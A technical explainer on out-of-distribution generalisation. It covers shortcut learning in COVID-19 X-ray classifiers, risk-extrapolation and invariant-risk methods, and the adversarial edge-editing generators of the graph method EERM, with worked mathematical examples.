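# Training models against adversarially generated environments that maximise the variance of risks

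## Why a model trained in one environment fails in another

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that pair an input with a label, such as an X-ray with a diagnosis or a research paper with its subject area. A model that predicts well on new examples from the same source may still predict badly on examples from other sources. Researchers call the ability to cope with new sources out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. One way to improve it is to train the model against an adversary, which alters the available data to create artificial settings across which the model's error varies as much as possible. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for network data in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* and called their method Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM). Poor performance on new sources also affects models trained on other kinds of data, and is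 well documented in medical imaging.

### The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data and examined what the networks had learned. Their first training set combined 112,120 X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, all negative, with 408 images from an online repository of figures from journal articles and websites, about three quarters of which were positive. Because every positive image came from the repository and nearly every negative one from the hospital, a network could get almost all the labels right by telling the two sources apart, without using any information from the lungs.

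DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.992 on held-out images from the original sources but 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, a loss of about half the margin over guessing. Training on the Valencia images and testing on the first set gave a similar drop, from 0.995 to 0.70. This surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer misleading cues in the Valencia images because the positive and negative cases came from one region.

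The laterality markers, small letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right, partly explained the failure. Their style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to an even chance. Only a handful of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted odds, since the positive images in the training set tended to show shoulders there. Simpler networks did not close the gap between internal and external performance.

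The networks had probably learned some genuine signs of disease too, because maps of the pixels that influenced their predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs. The practical harm seems to have been small. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study of COVID-19 X-ray collections, reports that tests for cues in sharpness and contrast were positive for a collection by computer scientists and negative for three curated by medical professionals. But the tests covered only those two kinds of cue, and collecting the data again is often impossible.

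### Environments, risk and ordinary training

An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital, one year or one social network. Let $P_e(x,y)$ stand for the distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in environment $e$, let $f$ be the model, and let $\ell$ be a loss function, which turns each prediction error into a number. The model's risk in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

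$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method, selects the model with the lowest average loss over all the training examples, whichever environment they come from. DeGrave and colleagues trained their classifiers this way, as the groups they were imitating had done.

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) distinguishes two forms, which can occur together. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a hospital sees the same kinds of cases in different proportions. Under concept shift, that relation changes. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, as a doctor would hope is true of the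 signs of disease in the lungs. A spurious feature's relation to the label changes between environments, as the marker style's did.

ERM gives weight to any feature that lowers the average loss, whether invariant or spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A feature $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the label $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, also of variance $\sigma^2$. The label causes a second feature, $X_2$, which equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The model is trained on two environments, with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$.

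The rule "predict $X_1$" is right on average in both environments, but its mean squared error is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Least squares on the pooled data, with equal amounts from each environment, arrives at a different rule:

$$\hat{Y}=\tfrac{1}{16}X_1+\tfrac{15}{16}X_2.$$

The pooled rule's error is below 1 in both environments, so it looks far better on the training data than the rule that uses only $X_1$. But if a new environment fixes $X_2$ at one million, the pooled rule predicts about 937,500 whatever the true label is, while the rule that uses only $X_1$ does as well as before.

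### The worst case over all environments

OOD generalisation asks for a model that still works in the least favourable environment. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all environments in which the model might have to operate, the problem is

$$\min_f\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\;R_e(f).$$

This objective selects the model whose highest risk across the environments in $\mathcal{E}$ is lowest. In the example above, $\mathcal{E}$ includes environments that move $X_2$ arbitrarily far, so only the rule "predict $X_1$" has a finite maximum risk.

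Training data cover only some members of $\mathcal{E}$, so worst-case training can only minimise the highest risk over the observed environments. In the example this makes matters slightly worse. The environment with $\sigma^2=20$ is the harder one for every linear rule, so worst-case training fits that environment and puts a weight of 20/21 on $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, a solution of worst-case training over the observed environments is also a stationary point of some weighted average of their risks. Reweighting the same environments does not discourage the use of a spurious feature that helps in all of them.

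Without further assumptions, no training procedure can guarantee a model that works in new environments. Two worlds could have identical training data, in which lung damage and marker style both predict the diagnosis perfectly. In new hospitals, only lung damage still predicts it in one world, and only marker style does in the other. A deterministic algorithm returns the same model in both worlds, so where lung damage and marker style disagree, that model must be wrong in at least one of them. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) restates a theorem by Ahuja and colleagues that every deterministic algorithm fails if the test environments can be any environments at all, even in linear classification with invariant features that separate the classes cleanly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*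 (2026) compares this situation to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that learning always needs some prior knowledge. Choosing the set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ therefore means making a substantive claim about the world.

### The invariance assumption

EERM and many related methods make the same claim: somewhere in the input there are features that predict the label equally well everywhere. Wu and colleagues put this as two conditions on a quantity $r$ that one can compute from the input. The invariance condition is

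$$p(y\mid r,e)=p(y\mid r),$$

which means that for someone who already knows $r$, the name of the environment gives no more information about the label. The sufficiency condition is that the label equals some function of $r$ plus independent noise, so that $r$ holds enough information for good prediction. Invariance alone would be too cheap. A model that ignores its input and always gives the same answer uses no unstable feature, and it is useless.

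Depending on the data, such an $r$ may not exist, and the reason can be as mundane as differences in labelling. One hospital may label a patient positive after a laboratory test, even if the lungs look clear, while another collection contains mostly cases with visible damage, so the relation between lungs and label differs between them. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by counting Valencia images as positive only where a radiologist had also noted evidence of the disease. This raised the external AUC of the networks trained in Valencia from 0.70 to 0.74, so differences in labelling explained little of the gap.

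If the assumption holds and the data come from several known environments, comparing the environments can help separate spurious features from reliable ones. Arjovsky and colleagues describe photographs of cows from two countries, where the cows stand on green pasture 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and pasture is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which marks it as spurious. The comparison misses spurious cues that are stable across the available environments. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so even the external AUC of 0.76 may be partly due to that difference.

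### One environment, or no environment labels

Many datasets don't allow environments to be compared, because standard practice is to pool and shuffle the examples, which discards the record of where each one came from. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) illustrates the problem with a small example. An invariant feature disagrees with the label 20% of the time in each of two environments, while a spurious feature disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. Comparing the two environments reveals which feature is stable. When they are mixed in equal parts, both features disagree with the label 20% of the time, so their relationship to the label no longer distinguishes them.

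Some methods try to recover the lost partition into environments. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021), for example, alternates between sorting the examples into groups and learning an invariant predictor across the groups. But Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that learning invariant features from unpartitioned data is impossible without additional information or built-in assumptions. Environment labels do not always solve the problem either. In the first X-ray dataset, the source of an image almost determined its label, and Janizek warned in the Allen School's account that the known techniques for mitigating such associations break down when the association is perfect.

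The difficulty is especially clear in graph data, for which Wu and colleagues designed EERM. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations or people joined by friendships, and each node has its own features. A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours, so after a few rounds the prediction for a node depends on its whole neighbourhood. The task is often to label the nodes of one large graph, which is usually the only graph available, so the training data come from a single environment. Wu and colleagues note that even when there are several graphs, there may be fewer than five.

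EERM responds to the shortage by generating environments. Several context generators each add or delete edges in the observed graph to produce a virtual environment, leaving the node labels unchanged. The GNN makes predictions in every virtual environment and so has a risk in each. During training, the generators adjust their edits to increase the variance of these risks, while the GNN adjusts its parameters to reduce a weighted sum of their variance and average. The hope is that a GNN that depends on spurious features will do better in some virtual environments than in others, and that the generators will produce environments that expose the difference. The impossibility results still apply, because the generators have only the observed data to work from. The method therefore needs an assumption about which edits the generators can make. For the X-ray classifiers, a generator would have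 to be able to change the markers without changing the lungs.

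## Why equal risks across environments point to invariant features

EERM uses its generators with an objective that researchers first devised for data from several known environments. The objective is to make risks both low and equal across environments. Fairness researchers had already proposed equal risk across groups of people as a goal in its own right. In OOD generalisation, equal risk is a means of removing spurious features, because a learner that relies on them tends to have unequal risks. But risks can also differ for reasons unrelated to spurious features, and a learner that relies on a spurious feature can still have equal risks.

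### Extrapolating from the observed environments

Worst-case training over the observed environments also covers every mixture of them. If 30% of the data come from one hospital and 70% from another, the risk on the mixture is 0.3 times the risk at one plus 0.7 times the risk at the other, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* widens the range of mixtures by allowing negative weights. Its minimax method, MM-REx, minimises the highest value among all combinations of the $K$ training risks whose weights $\lambda_e$ sum to 1 and do not fall below a chosen $\lambda_{\min}$:

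$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\;\sum_{e}\lambda_e R_e(f)=(1-K\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_e R_e(f).$$

The right-hand side follows because the highest combination gives the minimum weight to every environment except the one with the highest risk, which gets the remaining weight. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0, this is worst-case training over the observed environments. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, the method penalises differences between the risks more heavily, and in the limit it requires the risks to be exactly equal.

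In the Colored MNIST task, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits, a model has to tell low digits from high ones, and each digit is red or green. A rule based on colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time everywhere. Worst-case training over the two training environments favours colour, because its highest error is 20%, against 25% for shape. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the weights on the two environments can be 2 and −1, which raises the colour rule's weighted error to $2\times0.2-0.1=0.3$ and leaves the shape rule's at 0.25, so training favours shape. Any $\lambda_{\min}$ below −0.5 has the same effect. Weights of 8 and −7 give the colour rule an error of 90% and reproduce the test environment exactly, since only the colour's reliability varies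 between environments.

Some combinations correspond to no possible dataset. Weights of 12 and −11 would give the colour rule an error rate of 130%, because the combined distribution assigns negative probabilities to some digits. MM-REx can still use such a combination as a penalty, but its value is no longer the risk in any possible environment.

### How the objective weights each environment

The same paper found a second method, V-REx, simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx. V-REx minimises the sum of the training risks plus $\beta$ times their variance. Wu and colleagues adopted this objective for EERM but put the coefficient on the average risk instead. With $L_k$ for the risk in environment $k$ and $\bar L$ for the mean of the $K$ risks, EERM's learner minimises

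$$J=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k-\bar L)^2+\beta\bar L.$$

A larger $\beta$ therefore puts more weight on equalising the risks in V-REx and less in EERM. Setting $\beta=0$ turns V-REx into ERM, but removes the average risk from EERM's objective. A V-REx coefficient of $b$ corresponds to an EERM coefficient of $K/b$.

The gradient of $J$ shows how the objective treats each environment. Raising $L_k$ slightly also raises the mean, but the effect of the mean on the variance cancels, because the deviations from it sum to zero. This leaves

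$$\nabla J=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\nabla L_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{2}{K}(L_k-\bar L)+\frac{\beta}{K}.$$

Suppose the risks in three environments are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, and $\beta=0.5$. The mean is 0.6, so the weights are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The hardest environment gets most of the weight, and the weight on the easiest is negative, so the objective pushes the learner to do worse there. The weight is negative for any environment whose risk is more than $\beta/2$ below the mean, here below 0.35.

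The weights always sum to $\beta$. Dividing them by 0.5 gives −0.2, 0.2 and 1, the kind of combination MM-REx considers. Each gradient step therefore has the same direction as a step of ordinary training on an extrapolated environment, and the extrapolation changes as the risks do.

The risk in the easiest environment can still fall when its weight is negative. To first order, a change that lowers all three risks by 0.01 lowers $J$ by 0.005, so features that help in every environment still improve the objective. A change that lowers only the smallest risk by 0.01 raises $J$ by 0.001. On Colored MNIST, V-REx had lower training accuracy than ERM (71.5% against 87.4%) but higher accuracy in the test environment (68.7% against 17.1%). Worst-case training over the two observed environments would have chosen the model with a V-REx coefficient of 100. Larger coefficients raised the training risks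 further and made performance more even across environments.

The balance between the two terms also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying every loss by ten multiplies the average by ten and the variance by a hundred, so a value of $\beta$ that works for one loss function may not work for another.

### A worked example with two features

Wu and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small graph problem. Each node's label $y$ is the neighbourhood average of an invariant feature $x^1$ plus standard normal noise. Each node also has a spurious feature $x^2$, which is an effect of the labels, with its own standard normal noise and a term $\varepsilon$ that depends on the environment. In a citation network, $x^1$ might be a paper's publication venue, $y$ its subject area and $x^2$ its citation index. The learner predicts $\theta_1x^1+\theta_2x^2$, averaged over the neighbourhood, and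 should arrive at $[\theta_1,\theta_2]=[1,0]$.

The algebra in the paper treats the averaged $x^2$ as the node's own label plus noise, which is exact if each neighbourhood contains only the node itself. Let $\varepsilon_e$ be the effect in environment $e$, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ across environments, and let $A$ be the average of $(x^1)^2$ over the nodes. If $x^1$ averages zero, the risk is

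$$R(e)=(\theta_1+\theta_2-1)^2A+(1-\theta_2)^2+\theta_2^2+\theta_2^2\varepsilon_e^2.$$

ERM minimises the average of this expression, in which $s^2$ replaces $\varepsilon_e^2$. The first term vanishes when $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, and setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives the solution that Wu and colleagues state as their Proposition 1:

$$[\theta_1,\theta_2]=\left[\frac{1+s^2}{2+s^2},\;\frac{1}{2+s^2}\right].$$

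The table gives this solution for three values of $s$. The last column shows the risk in a new environment where the effect is 10. The ideal rule $[1,0]$ has a risk of 1 in every environment.

| $s$ | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Average training risk | Risk when $\varepsilon_e=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.50 | 25.3 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 1.7 |

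ERM relies most on the spurious feature when the training environments are most alike. It then has the lowest training risk and the highest risk in the new environment.

### Zero variance does not determine the answer

Proposition 2 in the same paper is that the variance of the risks reaches its minimum if and only if $[\theta_1,\theta_2]=[1,0]$. The "if" half is correct, since the risk of that rule is 1 in every environment. The "only if" half fails. Putting $\theta_2=0$ into the formula for the risk gives

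$$R(e)=(\theta_1-1)^2A+1,$$

which contains no $\varepsilon_e$. The risk is the same in every environment whatever $\theta_1$ is, so the variance is zero all along the line $\theta_2=0$. The rule $[0,0]$, which predicts zero for every node, has a constant risk of $A+1$, and $[5,0]$ has a constant risk of $16A+1$. A learner that minimised the variance alone could stop at either.

The mistake is in the proof, which requires the derivative of the squared risk $R(e)^2$. The risk is an average of squared errors, but the proof differentiates the average of the errors' fourth powers instead. This produces the condition $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, which the variance does not impose.

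The average-risk term in EERM's objective supplies the missing condition. Among the rules with $\theta_2=0$, it is lowest at $\theta_1=1$. However, it also reintroduces some of the attraction of the spurious feature. With $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, the variance of the risks is $\theta_2^4\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_e^2)$, which is almost flat near zero, while the average risk falls steadily as $\theta_2$ rises from zero. The minimum of the full objective therefore has a positive $\theta_2$ for every positive $\beta$. If the effect follows a normal distribution with $s=1$, setting the derivative to zero gives

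$$4\theta_2^3+\beta(3\theta_2-1)=0.$$

ERM's value for $\theta_2$ was 0.333. The equation gives 0.30 for $\beta=1$, 0.21 for $\beta=0.1$, 0.12 for $\beta=0.01$ and 0.06 for $\beta=0.001$. Once $\theta_2$ is small, halving it again requires a $\beta$ about eight times smaller, so in this example EERM's solution approaches the invariant rule slowly as $\beta$ shrinks and never quite reaches it.

The variance penalty can also fail to discourage the use of a spurious feature. If the effect is $+s$ in half of the environments and $-s$ in the other half, $\varepsilon_e^2$ is the same in all of them. The risks are then equal for every choice of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so the penalty is always zero.

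Equal risks can determine $\theta_1$ if the environments also vary the invariant feature. If an experimenter fixes $x^1$ at a value $x$ and lets the label respond, a rule with $\theta_2=0$ has a risk of $1+(1-\theta_1)^2x^2$, which stays the same as the size of $x$ changes only if $\theta_1=1$. The main theorem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses this approach for linear systems in which the training environments fix each feature in turn at three different values. If the mean squared errors are equal across those environments, the learner must be using the true causal coefficients, because any wrong coefficients would have to satisfy a quadratic equation at three points, and such an equation has at most two solutions. A second theorem does not assume linearity but requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs, an infinite set that no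 dataset can cover.

### When some environments are noisier than others

Both of these theorems also assume that the label is equally hard to predict from its causes whatever the values of the inputs. Without some such assumption, equal risks can point to the wrong feature. The example from Arjovsky and colleagues in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$ shows how badly this can go. The variance $\sigma^2$ of both $X_1$ and the label's noise is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A rule that predicts $aX_1+bX_2$ has a risk of

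$$\sigma^2\left[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\right]+b^2.$$

The two risks are equal only if the bracket is zero, which requires $a=0$ and $b=1$. The only linear rule with equal risks is therefore "predict $X_2$", which relies entirely on the spurious feature. The correct rule, "predict $X_1$", has risks of 10 and 20. Its average risk and variance are both higher, so no value of $\beta$ gives it a better score on EERM's objective.

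V-REx performed poorly in simulations of this kind. According to the paper that introduced it, the method does not distinguish between a poorly fitted environment and an inherently noisy one, so it can force predictions to be equally bad everywhere. Its sensitivity to differences in risk can be useful when only the mix of inputs changes, because it then directs a model of limited capacity towards the environments where it does worst.

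Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, avoids the problem with noise by looking for features on which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment, rather than comparing risks. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a number $w$ and penalises the squared slope of each environment's risk at $w=1$. For "predict $X_1$" the risk is $\sigma^2(1-w)^2+\sigma^2$, and its slope at $w=1$ is zero in both environments. For "predict $X_2$" the risk is $2\sigma^2(1-w)^2+w^2$, and its slope at $w=1$ is 2, which gives a penalty of 4 in both environments, so IRMv1 penalises only this spurious rule.

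*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) combines the two approaches by applying extrapolation to the IRMv1 penalty. The paper proves that a sufficiently low training loss guarantees a small IRMv1 penalty, so the penalty can be small even when a model achieves that loss through spurious features. The new penalty squares the slope for each example and then averages, whereas the original averages the slope over the examples and then squares it. This change allows weighted combinations of environments. The method uses either the highest extrapolated penalty, as in MM-REx, or the sum of the penalties plus a multiple of their variance, as in V-REx.

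In a simulation with two similar training environments, the average squared error in the weights on the invariant features was 0.80 with IRMv1, 0.50 with the variance version and 0.22 with the highest-penalty version. On four image datasets with a larger network, average accuracy was 68.2% with IRMv1, 69.3% with the variance version and 68.0% with the highest-penalty version. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the change in ranking to abrupt switches in which environment has the highest penalty, which they say make training unstable in large models.

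The new penalty also lacks IRMv1's protection against unequal noise, because squaring each example's slope before averaging stops the label noise from cancelling. In the example above, with normally distributed noise, the new penalties are 400 and 1,600 for "predict $X_1$" but only 92 and 172 for "predict $X_2$". The simulation did not test this weakness, because its label noise had the same variance in every environment.

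### Equal risk as a matter of probability

The coefficient $\beta$ is hard to choose because it has no natural meaning. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, replace it with a probability. They treat environments as random draws from some distribution, so that a learner has a distribution of risks, and they minimise the level that the risk stays below with probability $\alpha$. If the risks follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, that level is

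$$\mu+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution, is 0 for $\alpha=0.5$, 1.28 for $\alpha=0.9$ and 2.33 for $\alpha=0.99$. Minimising the average risk is thus the special case of an even chance, and a demand for greater certainty puts more weight on the spread.

For the risks 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, the estimated standard deviation is 0.46. The level is then 1.19 for $\alpha=0.9$ and 1.67 for $\alpha=0.99$, both higher than any observed risk. Eastwood and colleagues usually estimate the distribution with a smooth curve instead of assuming it is normal, but the curve also extends beyond the highest observed risk.

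This reading gives EERM's coefficient a meaning for any particular set of risks. The two objectives have gradients in the same direction when

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)=\frac{2(K-1)\sigma}{K\beta}.$$

For the three risks above and $\beta=0.5$, this gives $\alpha\approx0.89$, so training in effect aims for a low risk in about 89% of environments. If the deviations from the mean shrink to a tenth of their size, the same $\beta$ corresponds to $\alpha\approx0.55$, which is close to minimising the average. A fixed $\beta$ therefore enforces less robustness as the risks converge, which is why the learner still relied partly on the spurious feature in the two-feature example.

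As $\alpha$ approaches 1, quantile risk minimisation converges to what Eastwood and colleagues call a minimal invariant-risk predictor, provided that some predictor has equal and finite risks and that risks cannot be arbitrarily negative. Such a predictor has equal risks in all environments and the lowest risk of any predictor that does. EERM's Proposition 2 lacks the lowest-risk requirement. Eastwood and colleagues also prove that, in a linear setting with squared error, the causal predictor is the only minimal invariant-risk predictor if its risk is the same in every environment and the environments are varied enough for a certain system of quadratic equations to have a single solution. The proof does not require separate interventions on every feature.

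They checked this in a simulation with one cause and one effect of the label, in which only the noise in the effect varied between environments. With 1,000 environments and 200,000 examples in each, the learner's coefficients approached 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect as $\alpha$ approached 1. With fewer environments, the estimated quantiles were less accurate. The probabilistic interpretation also requires training and test environments to come from the same distribution. Virtual environments do not, because EERM's generators are trained to maximise the variance of the risks. In EERM, $\alpha$ therefore describes how strongly the objective penalises the spread of the risks and does not estimate the chance of success in a new environment.

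### EERM's theorems

Wu and colleagues support the objective with three theorems. They divide the GNN into an encoder, which turns a node's neighbourhood into a representation $z$, and a classifier, which predicts the label $y$ from $z$. The mutual information $I(y;z)$ measures how much information $z$ contains about the label. The conditional mutual information $I(y;e\mid z)$ measures how much more information the environment $e$ provides about the label once $z is known, and it is zero when the invariance condition holds.

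According to Theorem 1, reducing the average risk helps increase $I(y;z)$, and reducing the variance of the risks helps reduce $I(y;e\mid z)$. The claim about the average rests on a standard argument that the average loss bounds the information about the label that $z$ discards. The claim about the variance is less secure, because one step of the proof equates the average absolute deviation of the risks with their variance, which is a different quantity. Bounding the deviation by the square root of the variance would repair that step.

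More seriously, risks can be equal without invariance. Suppose that half of the patients at each of two hospitals show a certain sign on their X-rays. At one hospital, 90% of the patients with the sign and 30% of those without it have the disease. At the other, the figures are 70% and 10%. A classifier that gives probabilities of 80% and 20% has an average log loss of 0.50 at both hospitals, and it is also the best classifier based on that sign for the pooled data. The variance of the risks is zero, yet knowing which hospital a patient attended would still help predict the diagnosis. Reducing the variance can therefore encourage invariance but does not guarantee it.

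Theorem 2 shows that if the representation $z$ satisfies the invariance condition and is maximally informative about the label, the model that predicts the expected label given $z$ minimises the worst-case risk over all environments. Besides the invariance assumption, the theorem requires that the input consist of the invariant quantity $r$ and a remainder whose relation to the label can change arbitrarily between environments. For any environment, the proof constructs another in which the remainder is independent of the label. Using the remainder does not improve predictions there, so a model that uses it cannot have a lower worst-case risk.

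"Maximally informative" needs to mean most informative among invariant representations, though the theorem does not state this restriction. In the two-feature example, $x^2$ is an effect of the label and so carries information about the label's noise that $x^1$ lacks. Without the restriction, the most informative representation would include $x^2$ and violate invariance. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* credits Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) with proving the restricted version under fairly general assumptions.

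Theorem 3 shows that optimising the objective lowers an upper bound on the model's error in a new environment, provided the representation loses as much information about the label there as it did in training. The error is measured by how far the model's predicted probabilities diverge from the true ones. The bound combines the information that the representation loses, the classifier's error given the representation, and the label's dependence on the environment, $I(y;e\mid z)$. Wu and colleagues note that the condition holds if the representation is sufficient in every environment, but training data alone cannot confirm that. A supporting lemma applies only to values of $z$ that occur in all environments, so it does not cover nodes unlike any seen in training.

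All three theorems use an average and a variance over real environments. In training, EERM instead computes them over the graphs its generators produce, so the theorems apply to the trained model only to the extent that those graphs differ from one another the way real environments do.

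## How the context generators work and what they are driven to produce

The context generators supply the graphs whose risks EERM's objective compares. With $K$ generated graphs in place of real environments, the problem that Wu and colleagues set out is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathrm{Var}\{L_1,\dots,L_K\}+\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k,\qquad L_k=L(g_{w_k^*}(G),Y;\theta),$$

$$\text{where}\quad [w_1^*,\dots,w_K^*]=\arg\max_{w_1,\dots,w_K}\mathrm{Var}\{L(g_{w_k}(G),Y;\theta):1\le k\le K\}.$$

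Here $G$ is the observed graph, $Y$ the node labels, $\theta$ the learner's parameters and $g_{w_k}$ the generator with parameters $w_k$. This is a bilevel problem because its constraint is itself an optimisation problem, in which the generators maximise the variance for the given $\theta$. The algorithm alternates between a few updates of the generators and one update of the learner, without solving the inner problem completely.

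### From scores to an edited graph

Each generator is a table of numbers, not a neural network. For a graph with $N$ nodes, generator $k$ has an $N\times N$ matrix of scores, in which $\pi^k_{nm}$ is the score for editing the connection from node $n$ to node $m$. A softmax turns the scores in row $n$ into probabilities:

$$p(a^k_{nm})=\frac{\exp(\pi^k_{nm})}{\sum_{m'}\exp(\pi^k_{nm'})}.$$

In a graph with four nodes, for example, a row with scores of 0, 1, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.175, 0.475, 0.175 and 0.175. The generator then draws $s$ edits for each node from these probabilities and records them in a matrix $B^k$, with 1 for each selected pair and 0 elsewhere. If two draws for a node select the same pair, they count as one edit, so each row has at most $s$ edits.

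The edited graph has the adjacency matrix

$$A^k=A+B^k\circ(\bar A-A).$$

The original adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and $\bar A$ has a 1 wherever two different nodes do not. The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose a generator selects two papers with no citation between them. The entry in $A$ is 0 and the entry in $\bar A$ is 1, so the new entry is $0+1\times(1-0)=1$, which adds an edge. If the two papers already share an edge, the new entry is $1+1\times(0-1)=0$, which deletes the edge. Selecting a node's connection to itself changes nothing, because both matrices have a 0 there.

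The formula treats the two directions of an edge separately. A draw in node 1's row can connect node 1 to node 2 without changing node 2's row, so a GNN may use node 2's features to predict node 1's label but not node 1's features to predict node 2's label. Wu and colleagues do not describe a step that restores the symmetry of an undirected graph.

Because real graphs are sparse, most early edits add edges. Cora, one of the citation networks in the experiments, has 2,703 papers and 5,278 edges, which fill 0.14% of the adjacency matrix. If all scores start equal and each node gets one edit, a generator adds about 2,700 edges and deletes about four. A paper in Cora has 3.9 neighbours on average, so with five edits per node, the new neighbours usually outnumber the old ones.

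A single edit can change a prediction considerably when a node has few neighbours. Suppose a GNN averages a score over a node and its neighbours, and a higher average means more confidence in the correct label. A node with four neighbours has an average of 0.2, which gives a logistic loss of 0.60. Adding a neighbour with a score of −2 lowers the average to −0.17, which makes the prediction wrong and raises the loss to 0.78. Adding one with a score of 2 raises the average to 0.5 and lowers the loss to 0.47. In Amazon-Photo, a network of products that customers often buy together, a product has about 31 neighbours. With the same starting average, adding a neighbour with a score of −2 would raise the loss only from 0.60 to 0.63.

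The generators leave the node features and labels unchanged. The learner's loss on an edited graph therefore still uses the original labels, which is appropriate only if the edits would not have changed those labels. Fixed features also limit which environments a generator can imitate. In Wu and colleagues' two-feature example, a change of environment shifts the spurious feature of every node by the same amount, $\varepsilon$. The average over any set of neighbours contains the same shift, so editing the edges cannot imitate a change in $\varepsilon$.

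### How REINFORCE updates the scores

The learner can use ordinary gradient descent because its loss on a given graph changes smoothly with its parameters. This does not work for the generators, because an edge is either present or absent. A slight change in a score usually leaves the sampled graph unchanged, so it does not show whether a larger change would help.

REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, avoids this difficulty by adjusting the probabilities of the edits. It uses the identity

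$$\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}[J]=\mathbb{E}\big[J\,\nabla_w\log p_w(A)\big],$$

where $J$ is the reward and $p_w(A)$ the probability of sampling the edits that produced graph $A$. The right-hand side contains no derivative of the reward. It is enough to sample a graph, compute the reward and move the scores in the direction that makes those edits more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. For a softmax, drawing edit $m$ changes each score in the row by the learning rate times

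$$J\,(1-p_m)\ \text{for the drawn edit}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -J\,p_{m'}\ \text{for every other edit } m'.$$

For example, a row might have two possible edits, each with probability 0.5, where the first earns a reward of 0.09 and the second earns 0.01. With a learning rate of 1, drawing the first edit raises its score by 0.045 and lowers the second's by the same amount. Drawing the second raises its score by only 0.005 and lowers the first's by that amount. On average, each draw therefore raises the first edit's score by 0.02 and lowers the second's by 0.02.

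The individual updates are noisy because the reward is a variance, which is never negative, so every sampled edit becomes more likely, even a poor one. Subtracting a typical reward, known as a baseline, reduces this noise. With a baseline of 0.05, either draw in the example would raise the first score by 0.02 and lower the second by 0.02, which removes the noise without changing the average update. Wu and colleagues' algorithm does not use a baseline.

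The reward also contains little information about individual edits, because all the generators receive the same one, the variance of the $K$ risks. With five generators and one edit per node on Amazon-Photo's 7,650 nodes, one reward covers 38,250 edits. An edit that raised the risk in a hard graph gets the same reward as one that slightly lowered it, and the updates can distinguish the two only over many samples.

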